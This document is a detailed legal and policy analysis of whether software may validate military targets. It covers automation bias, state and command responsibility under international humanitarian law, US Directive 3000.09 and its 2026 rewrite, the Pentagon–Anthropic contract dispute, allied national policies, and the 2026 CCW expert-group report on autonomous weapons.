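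Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still opposes letting a machine decide in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The example supports using a machine as a check more clearly than it supports keeping the final decision human, because a human made the decision that failed. Ramos's argument for human decisions therefore depends on the claim that machines would do worse in close ground combat.

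### Three ways to combine people and software

An analyst can judge the target first and have software look for mistakes afterwards. In the warehouse example, the analyst reads the folder and records a conclusion, then the software searches for an expired report, a no-strike entry or one source counted twice. The analyst has to think before seeing a machine's answer, and if every objection blocks approval of the target until someone resolves it, the software can only make the process safer. But this takes time, and people may be tempted to override the objections, as commanders at CENTCOM reportedly did with warnings about old intelligence.

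Most decision-support software proposes targets for a person to check, which is the only practical way to search thousands of buildings. This arrangement is also the most exposed to automation bias, because the reviewer starts from the software's conclusion and may see only the evidence the software selected. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which they do nothing because no alert appeared. Reviewers who wait for the software to flag problems are open to both kinds of error.

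In the third arrangement, a person and the software assess the same target separately, and a second person examines every disagreement. This gives the best protection against one misleading the other, and it produces a record of which was right, which shows whether either is getting worse. But it uses the most staff and creates more disagreements over lawful targets. If the software recognises 95 percent of lawful targets and the person 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only about 86 percent of them. Separate assessments also give little protection if both rely on the same outdated database.

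A headquarters can combine these methods. Software could narrow 1,000 buildings to the 68 worth examining, and reviewers could then examine the raw evidence on each one and record their own view before seeing the software's score. If the queue also included some buildings the software had not flagged, reviewers could not assume that each one was probably a target. This would take longer than a quick approval, but it would usually be feasible when the strike is weeks away.

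### The state's responsibility

If the process fails and the warehouse turns out to be full of families, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Article 4 of the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own. Armed forces are such organs, so hostilities they conduct with the aid of AI are attributable to the state (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). Under Article 7, this is true even when soldiers exceed their authority. A state therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming the software or an analyst who ignored the rules.

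Attribution does not prove a breach, because a reasonable mistake made after a proper check does not violate the law. But a state can be responsible even if nobody identifies a guilty individual. If the analysts knew that a database was out of date and the commander did not, the state answers for all of them. A party that violates the Protocol must also pay compensation if the case demands it, although victims rarely have a court that can order the payment. Attribution is more complicated when a non-state armed group uses the software.

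### What commanders must do

The Protocol requires commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their command and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. A commander who relies on human review therefore has to provide enough trained reviewers and give them access to the underlying intelligence and time to read it. The commander should also investigate if the reviewers reject no targets for a month.

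Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, military commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures against them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent. But a subordinate must have committed a crime, and software is not a subordinate and cannot commit one. If the approver honestly believed a wrong recommendation, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

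Lawyers judge commanders by what a reasonable commander would have done, and Woodcock and Dorsey see a further danger in this standard. If rapid approval of machine-generated targets becomes normal, it may start to look reasonable, and more deaths will pass as honest mistakes.

### What the approver has to have known

The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. The prosecution must prove intent and knowledge unless another standard applies, and ICC judges have generally held that taking a known risk is not enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a lower standard in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, another Bosnian Serb general in the siege of Sarajevo, when it held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly but not merely negligently.

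Suppose an officer approves a warehouse as a target because the software scored it at 96. If he examined the evidence and reasonably believed it, he has committed no crime, and probably has not breached the duty to verify. If he knew that such scores were often wrong in that town and approved the target anyway, he was reckless. He might be guilty under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, but probably not under the ICC's. If he never looked at the evidence, he was at least negligent, which is not enough for a conviction at either court. A prosecutor could argue that he deliberately avoided finding out, which comes closer to recklessness.

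Bo and Dorsey point out that if a system is right 90 percent of the time, its users know in advance that one in ten of its targets will not be legitimate. An officer who approves 1,000 such targets without checking them can be practically certain that about 100 are wrong. One could argue that he therefore knows he is attacking civilians, even if he doesn't know which of the targets are civilians.

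Every commander in a long war knows that some strikes will hit the wrong people. The usual view is that this doesn't show intent to attack civilians, because the law judges each attack separately and in each one the commander believes the target is probably a fighter. That is probably right about intent, but it doesn't excuse the commander from checking. If an easy check would have found half the errors, the commander's knowledge of the error rate is good evidence that skipping it was reckless.

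Minab raises the same question about an institution. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst who said in a Sky documentary that analysts routinely warned senior staff about records that had gone years without review. Internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but the analyst said leaders considered the existing upkeep acceptable. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that this bears on whether the authorities knew or should have known that someone might mistake a civilian building for a target. If the authorities should have known but did not, that could help establish that the United States broke the duty to verify, but it would not by itself prove that any individual intentionally attacked a school.

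Singh worries that the final operator will be a rubber stamp, yet held legally responsible for outcomes he could not realistically predict or prevent. That is a real risk in disciplinary proceedings, where superiors may want someone to blame. It is less likely in a war crimes trial, because prosecutors would find it hard to prove what the operator knew when he had so little time and information.

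### Would removing the approver leave nobody to punish?

Critics of automation argue that if nobody judges the individual target, nobody has the state of mind that a war crime requires. The commentary in Responsible Statecraft applies a version of this argument to opaque systems, where an approver can't state the basis for the decision. The reply is that the people who deploy the software remain answerable. More than 100 governments in a UN expert group have accepted that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", according to Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult*.

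The reply works well for the worst conduct. A commander who sets a system to strike every adult man in a district, knowing that most are civilians, intends to attack civilians just as much as a commander who gives a platoon the same order. Someone who deploys software after seeing that it can't tell a clinic from a barracks is at least reckless. Probably nobody is criminally liable when a well-tested system makes a rare mistake, but the same is true when a careful officer makes one.

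Replacing a human validator with software could leave nobody to convict, even though the victims suffer the same wrong. A human who saw children in the footage and approved the strike anyway could be guilty of a war crime. Software that approved the strike from the same footage would have no guilty mind, and the commander who installed it might only have been careless about testing. The developer is also unlikely to be convicted, since the Rome Statute generally requires someone who assists a crime to act for the purpose of facilitating it.

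States could narrow the gap by punishing carelessness under their own military law. The United States already can, because negligent dereliction of duty is an offence under its Uniform Code of Military Justice. This offence is less grave than a war crime, but it fits a general who fielded an untested validator better than a charge that requires proof of intent to kill civilians.

Keeping a human approver does not guarantee that anyone is punished for an error. People approved the Belgrade target at several levels, and the most severe known penalty was a dismissal. A hurried approver can also make it harder to establish who is responsible, because the commander can cite the human check while the approver cites the software. If one general had signed an order that let the software validate targets, set its threshold and attached its test results, investigators would at least know whose decision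 to examine. This supports making deployment decisions explicit, which armed forces could do while keeping the reviewers.

Investigators also need records. States must suppress violations of IHL and prosecute the most serious ones, but the law gives them wide discretion over how to investigate. The Just Security article warns that opaque software can prevent investigators from learning why it recommended a target, although digital logs can also preserve more than people remember. To judge whether the approver actually checked the target, investigators would need to know which files the approver opened and for how long, what error rate the staff had been told to expect, and how often that approver had rejected targets.

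## What do military doctrine and national policy require?

A commander could use software to validate targets only if both IHL and his own government's rules allowed it. Governments set out their rules in documents that are not equally binding. A statute binds the armed forces and a defence ministry's directive binds the ministry's staff, until the body that issued it changes it. Doctrine describes how to conduct operations, and commanders can usually depart from it for good reason. Strategies and press statements mostly announce intentions.

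### What the American directive means by human judgment

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012. Its latest update was in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

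The directive does not define "appropriate", and the requirement concerns the weapon's design. A commander who chooses the type of target and the area and hours of the search has exercised some judgment over the use of force, even if he never sees the vehicle the weapon strikes. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a policy but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

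Under the directive, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. The Harpy is autonomous because people choose only the kinds of radar it may attack. A SPICE-250 that flies to its assigned target is semi-autonomous, but one that searched an area for any self-propelled gun would be autonomous.

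The distinction is less clear for missiles that lock on after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the chance that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Two identical missiles could therefore fall into different classes depending on how their crews use them.

American officials often describe the directive as stricter than it is. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official said in June 2026 that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the directive's 2023 revision, had already written in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that no such requirement exists. The text supports him because it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that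 choose their own targets, which would be unnecessary if an operator had to choose every target.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

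At the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Before fielding, the officials need a completed legal review and test results from realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to fool the weapon. They also need a plan for monitoring changes in the environment, the data and the way forces use the weapon. Such monitoring would help with software like Shaya's radar network, whose accuracy fell sharply when the scenery changed.

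An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings change enough to fall outside the original approval. For example, a munition approved for use against warships at sea would presumably need another review before anyone used it against lorries in a town.

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles or bases from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not fire at people. It makes a similar exception for supervised weapons that protect deployed drones, and another for weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any other autonomous weapon.

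The officials judge a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone launches it, and the review doesn't require anyone to confirm individual targets later. The directive requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate.

### Why a planning tool may fall outside the directive

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. Software that moves a warehouse from the candidate list to the joint target list does not fire a weapon, so its developers could argue that they do not need senior approval.

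The bomb would probably not need it either. Suppose a planner takes the warehouse from the list and a pilot enters its coordinates. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which the planner and pilot have done. The definition doesn't require them to judge whether the building is lawful to attack. The bomb is therefore semi-autonomous and exempt, even though no person has validated the warehouse.

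Targeting software might count as part of a weapon system, because the department's dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons together with all the related equipment they need. This argument is strongest when the software sends targets directly to the weapon. If no operator selects anything in between, the software and weapon together can select and engage targets on their own, which fits the definition of an autonomous weapon. The argument is much weaker for a validator that only updates a list.

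CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, proposes closing the gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. It accepts that this requires a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the definitions need updating but favours a more modest change. A broad definition would require three very senior officials to review a lot of ordinary office software, but a narrower one could cover only programs that record a target as lawful without a person's decision.

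In the meantime, weaker rules apply to planning tools. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including some that automatically identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers the results, which GAO published in October. Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

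Some of these projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The division that teaches the rest of the department about the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026. GAO's Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction.

### What the law of war manual and targeting doctrine say

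The Department of Defense's law of war manual says there is no general ban on autonomy in weapons. It says that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons, not weapons, and that an inanimate object could not have an obligation anyway. A weapon therefore doesn't have to make legal determinations, though it may make factual ones, such as whether to fire. The manual also says that users of weapons with more sophisticated autonomous functions may have to take more precautions.

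This is close to the argument that people have the duty to verify targets but may use machines to carry it out. That argument fits a Harpy matching a radar signal, because people settled the legal question before launch, better than it fits the warehouse, where the manual leaves legal conclusions to people but does not specify how closely they must examine each building.

Targeting doctrine is more specific about who validates targets. The 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60* and the Joint Chiefs' 2016 instruction assign validation to a commander's intelligence, operations and legal staff, and neither provides for software to make the decision. However, commanders must follow American joint doctrine only when they don't judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. A commander who departed from the procedure would have to justify the decision to superiors but would not automatically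 have broken any law.

The Joint Staff approved a new edition in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg saw a copy, and NDTV republished its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future of targeting says that humans currently initiate actions, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

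These passages are forecasts. "Initiates actions" could mean that software launches a strike, or only that it sends a surveillance drone for another look. Elsewhere the document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. The document keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. The passage most immediately useful for validation says that AI may compare data from several platforms to corroborate it, which would help assess reliability.

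None of the passages Bloomberg quotes assigns validation to software. The edition states that AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice and cited no rule that would prevent it from changing.

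### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

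Anthropic argues that its technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The first argument could stop applying as models improve, but the second would not.

The Pentagon's demand rests on the principle that the law limits what the armed forces may do and a supplier should add no further limits. The case for this is strong, because commanders answer to an elected government, while a company's managers do not, and a force that depends on a program in wartime can't have its maker withdraw it during an operation. The weakness is that IHL does not expressly require a person to verify each target, so a contract that allows any lawful use also allows a machine to verify targets whenever the other conditions of the law are met. Anthropic's terms were stricter than the law on this point, and the Pentagon wanted them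 removed.

The dispute was about weapons more than headquarters software. Claude was already helping staff find points of interest in Iran, and the two published restrictions would not obviously have stopped an officer from approving its suggestions after a glance. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. By late October, the company was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to that label, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

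### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not direct the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. Reviewing strikes the next day and adjusting the software could arguably meet that definition, although Article 57 requires verification before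 an attack.

Other parts of the memorandum support stricter checks. Agencies must test and validate the AI they adopt, and the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for doing so within 120 days. Commanders remain accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy, but that passage does not mention civilians in a war zone. The rules on suppliers largely match Hegseth's position. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The memorandum is also to have a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

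Opinions differ on how dangerous the rewrite is. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war, and wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. Horowitz was less worried about the directive because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. He saw more benefit in a statute that makes a human central to decisions on the use of force.

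### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Liang reports that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to record its target selection data and logic, which investigators would need after a strike like the one on Minab.

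The draft would make the existing senior review a legal requirement and create a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check test results.

Whether the proposed ban would cover target validation at a headquarters depends on its exact wording. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS describes the same ban as covering the planning of attacks. A ban on unsupervised planning would plainly cover validation, but a ban on unsupervised force might not, because a pilot still releases the bomb. NOTUS also notes that the bill does not specify what that human judgment would involve.

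Two U.S. Senate bills show how hard the gap is to close. The *HALO Act* (2026), from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets. Maven seems to perform those functions, but a planning tool could again be excluded because it is not a weapon system. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), from the Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly, likewise defines ultimate human responsibility "with respect to a weapon system". The committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's text.

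The House version is shorter and more deferential. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive while considering many of the same issues. By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers had not agreed on a final text by mid-November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which may improve the prospects for the Senate language if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

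### NATO, Britain and France

NATO has the clearest published rule on planned targets. Its 2021 targeting doctrine assigns validation to the task force commander or a delegate. A program could prepare the target folder and even recommend a decision, but a person is expected to make it. The rule is only doctrine, and member states keep their own policies.

NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, cover AI in general and are looser. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes them as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. A commander who took responsibility for a well-tested validator could claim to have met both conditions, so the principles alone don't settle who must examine the target.

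The United Kingdom requires "appropriate human oversight" under Joint Service Publication 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024. The ministry's wider policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A ship's crew facing hypersonic missiles, for example, may need defences that open fire faster than a person can react. British policy therefore requires human involvement but does not require a person to validate each target.

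France rules out fully autonomous weapons but permits partially autonomous ones. Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine beyond human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee distinguished such weapons from partially autonomous ones. Commanders who have assessed the situation may assign tasks such as identification, classification and engagement to a partially autonomous weapon, within limits they set and on their own responsibility.

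A French commander could therefore presumably let a weapon confirm that a vehicle belongs to an approved type. The United States would classify that weapon as autonomous and France as partially autonomous, so French and American officials may mean different things when they reject "fully autonomous weapons".

### Israel, China and Russia

Israel has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. The army says its internal directives require analysts to check every target. By that account, Israeli policy requires human validation of individual targets, and on paper does so more plainly than the American directive. But the directives are secret, and the intelligence officers who spoke about Lavender described a very different practice. The Israeli Supreme Court demanded thoroughly verified information in 2006, but the judges were addressing how good the information must be and had no reason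 then to say whether a person must assess it.

China's clearest public statement is a December 2021 position paper on military AI, in which it said that states should keep the relevant weapon systems under human control and make sure that people can stop them at any time. The paper does not call for a person to confirm each target first, and the ability to stop a weapon is useful only if somebody is watching and has a reason to intervene. The Chinese armed forces have not published targeting rules that show who validates a target or whether software may do so.

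Russia accepts the general principle of human control but wants each state to choose its form. It told the UN in 2024 that control need not be direct and can also take the form of limits on a weapon's targets, area and operating time. This is similar to the British view that people can exercise control by setting the limits beforehand. Britain publishes the directive that its staff must follow, but Russia has published little about how its forces apply the principle. Article 57 binds Chinese and Russian commanders regardless of their governments' policies.

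### How the policies compare

None of these countries is known to require human validation of each target in its own legislation, so the table compares policy and doctrine.

| | Must a person validate a target planned at headquarters? | Must a person confirm a target that the weapon finds? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes in the last public doctrine; the 2026 edition is unpublished | No, but most such weapons need senior approval |
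| NATO | Yes, the commander or a delegate | Left open, with clear human responsibility |
| United Kingdom | Human oversight required, with NATO doctrine as the model | Not always; people may set limits beforehand |
| France | Yes when it follows NATO doctrine | Not always; commanders may assign the task within limits |
| Israel | Yes, by the army's account of secret directives | No published rule |
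| China | No published rule | Left open, but people must be able to stop the weapon |
| Russia | No published rule | Left open; the state chooses the form of control |

The firmest answers in the table come from doctrine written when everyone assumed a person would validate targets. Its drafters were mostly deciding which officer should sign off, so the doctrine is weak evidence that they considered and rejected validation by software.

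Policy can also be stricter than the law. IHL does not require two rounds of approval by senior Pentagon officials, and a state may require a human reviewer even where tests show that the reviewer adds nothing. But a government can withdraw such rules quickly. In October 2024, a Biden administration framework barred American agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system was rigorously tested and overseen by trained people. One sentence in Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded the Biden memorandum behind that framework, along with its "associated guidance".

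No president can remove the customary duty to verify targets by changing Pentagon policy. If the Pentagon deleted "appropriate levels of human judgment" from its directive, an American commander with three weeks to decide whether to strike a warehouse would still have to have an analyst examine the evidence whenever that was feasible and would make a mistake less likely.

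## What are states negotiating internationally?

A government can rewrite its own directives in a few months, so many states want an international agreement on weapons that choose their own targets. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties include all the major military powers, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

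The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. In 2023 they asked the Group to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether that would be a treaty or something weaker. The Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a single draft, the "rolling text", as the talks went on. Decisions require consensus, so any party can block them. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), India, Israel, Russia and the United States had repeatedly used this rule to stop treaty negotiations from starting.

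### Which weapons the June draft covers

Paragraph 1 of the draft of 5 June 2026 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and linked technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without operator intervention. Subparagraph 1A excludes a system when the people behind the attack, from its planners to those who carry it out, determine "the specific target or group of targets". It does not exclude a system merely because people have chosen a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The definition therefore covers a Harpy searching for any hostile radar, but not a SPICE-250 flying to its assigned target.

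The Group has argued for two years about how to join the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage" in its definition. Its draft of November 2024, which Sari quotes, used "identify and/or select, and engage". If "and" joins all three, the rules cover only weapons that do all three on their own. Suppose a drone finds a lorry, classifies it as a rocket launcher and picks it out from several others. Before attacking, it shows an operator a picture and a button marked "confirm identification", which the operator presses within a second. The drone's owner could argue that a person identified the target, so the rules don't apply. With "or" between "identify" and "select", the drone would still meet the definition because it selected the target itself.

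Sari thinks neither word works, because people and machines share both functions, as they do with the Harpy. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari recommends returning to the May 2025 wording, "select and engage", on the understanding that selecting includes identifying. The rules would then still cover a weapon if a person made only a token contribution to one function.

This fixes paragraph 1 but leaves the same weakness in 1A, because "determines" sets no minimum amount of checking. If pressing the button counts as determining the specific target, the drone is still excluded. States could correct this by requiring that the person have evidence about the target and time to examine it.

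### What people would have to do

Paragraph 12 calls for human judgement and control at a level that suits the operational context and the system. Delegations have complained that this is vague. Subparagraph 12A is more specific and requires a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human".

Those words could mean that a human must be answerable for the assessment while a machine carries out parts of it, or that a human, and not a machine, must make the assessment. Under the first reading, a commander who uses a Harpy is responsible for relying on the weapon's match. The second, taken strictly, requires a person to conclude that the particular radar is a lawful target, which is impossible before the weapon has found it. Sari argues that only the first reading is tenable, because the second would outlaw every weapon that the draft sets out to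 regulate.

An intermediate reading is possible. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had a longer sentence, which asked for a human assessment "in particular with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions". A person can assess those effects before launch by considering what the weapon is likely to strike, in what area and with what danger to civilians. On that reading, a human must make a legal assessment, but the Harpy can still be lawful. The weapon still picks the specific radar to attack, so the sentence would not require anyone to check that radar.

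Subparagraph 15C requires the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December draft had left out an earlier version of this requirement, and Human Rights Watch asked for its return in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). Sari treats the requirement as a condition for delegation, meaning that armed forces could give a system a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform and account afterwards for how it did.

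Much depends on what "adequately" means. In a United Nations transcript from September, Australia supports the qualifier and explains that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure compliance with IHL. This aim is sensible, but it doesn't give testers a numerical threshold. Shaya's radar network would have seemed predictable if it had been tested only in familiar scenery.

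### The dispute over who determines that an attack is lawful

At its last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the Group worked from a draft report that renumbered the paragraphs, and the argument over 12A resumed in another form. In den Bosch proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon will comply with IHL. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the reactions.

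Israel objected that IHL does not require a human determination, and that the clause could imply that each use of a weapon needs one. It wanted the text to require only that the weapon's use comply with the law, and to leave open how people ensure this. Norway, by contrast, objected that the clause suggested a determination before activation is always enough, although the duty of constant care in Article 57 can require people to reassess when circumstances change. It wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements while the weapon operates.

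Singapore considered a similar Irish proposal impossible to apply to air defences, which may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat. Norway replied that if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, somebody must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment, but that it was not asking for constant control.

This reply works for the air defence gun, because its crew can make the necessary judgements before the threat appears. It is much more demanding for a loitering munition without a data link. Nobody could make a new judgement during the flight if the law required one, so Norway's wording would limit such weapons to times and places where nothing relevant is likely to change. Pakistan similarly distinguished care from capacity, since a commander may act diligently before launch and still be unable to restrain the weapon afterwards.

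The ICRC's representative held that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. Many delegations could accept this position.

### What changed in the final report

The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, alongside the June text and two drafts of the report.

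One change reordered the phrase "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel had supported the new order because the old one could suggest that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Pakistan had opposed it because "control" without "human" in front could include a machine controlling itself. Greece accepted the change because the next sentence says that human beings exercise the control.

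Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the report's adoption, in den Bosch clarified the definition by recording how the Group understood it. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A "specific group of targets" means a grouping that people have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If people name only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system still meets the definition. The Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction.

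The emphasis on capability also makes the confirmation button harder to use as a loophole. The drone can do everything without the button, so it meets the main definition even when an operator presses the button. Its owner could still invoke the exclusion, which depends on what people did in the attack.

Other provisions were dropped, including a paragraph in the December draft with an instruction for states to refrain from making or transferring weapons that can't be used in compliance with IHL. In den Bosch, who removed it, explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September.

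France later listed more gaps at a September meeting to prepare for the Convention's review conference. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, these were legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters, technical details of testing, and the practical side of accountability. The missing limit on mission parameters matters most for validation, because a weapon that changed its own target profile in flight could strike things nobody had judged to be lawful targets.

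Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States welcomed the result, particularly the definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgement.

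The report is not binding. Turkey stated for the record that the report creates no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control.

### What the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but considered it too weak to become a treaty without changes. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions, which it presents as going beyond existing law.

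The first would ban autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters at significant risk. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them, and that police would adopt them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

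The second would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts contained this limit. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus can gain and lose its status as a military objective as its use changes. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before a weapon strikes it.

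These rules would be easier to apply than a general requirement of human judgement, because an inspector could learn much from the weapon's target profiles. They would also prohibit some lawful attacks. A lorry carrying rockets across an empty desert is a military objective only because of its use, so the rules would bar an autonomous weapon from attacking it even if the weapon could reliably detect the rockets.

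The ban on targeting people would likewise apply however accurate the machines became. If tests showed that a weapon recognised surrender better than soldiers do, the ICRC's first argument would be much weaker. Its concerns about policing and proliferation would remain, because criminals could also use a weapon that reliably finds people.

### What the main powers and the treaty supporters want

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the Convention, more than half of its membership. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted 66 such parties in August. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would not settle the open questions, and warned against many national interpretations. South Africa also wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, but asked states not to move the talks to another forum.

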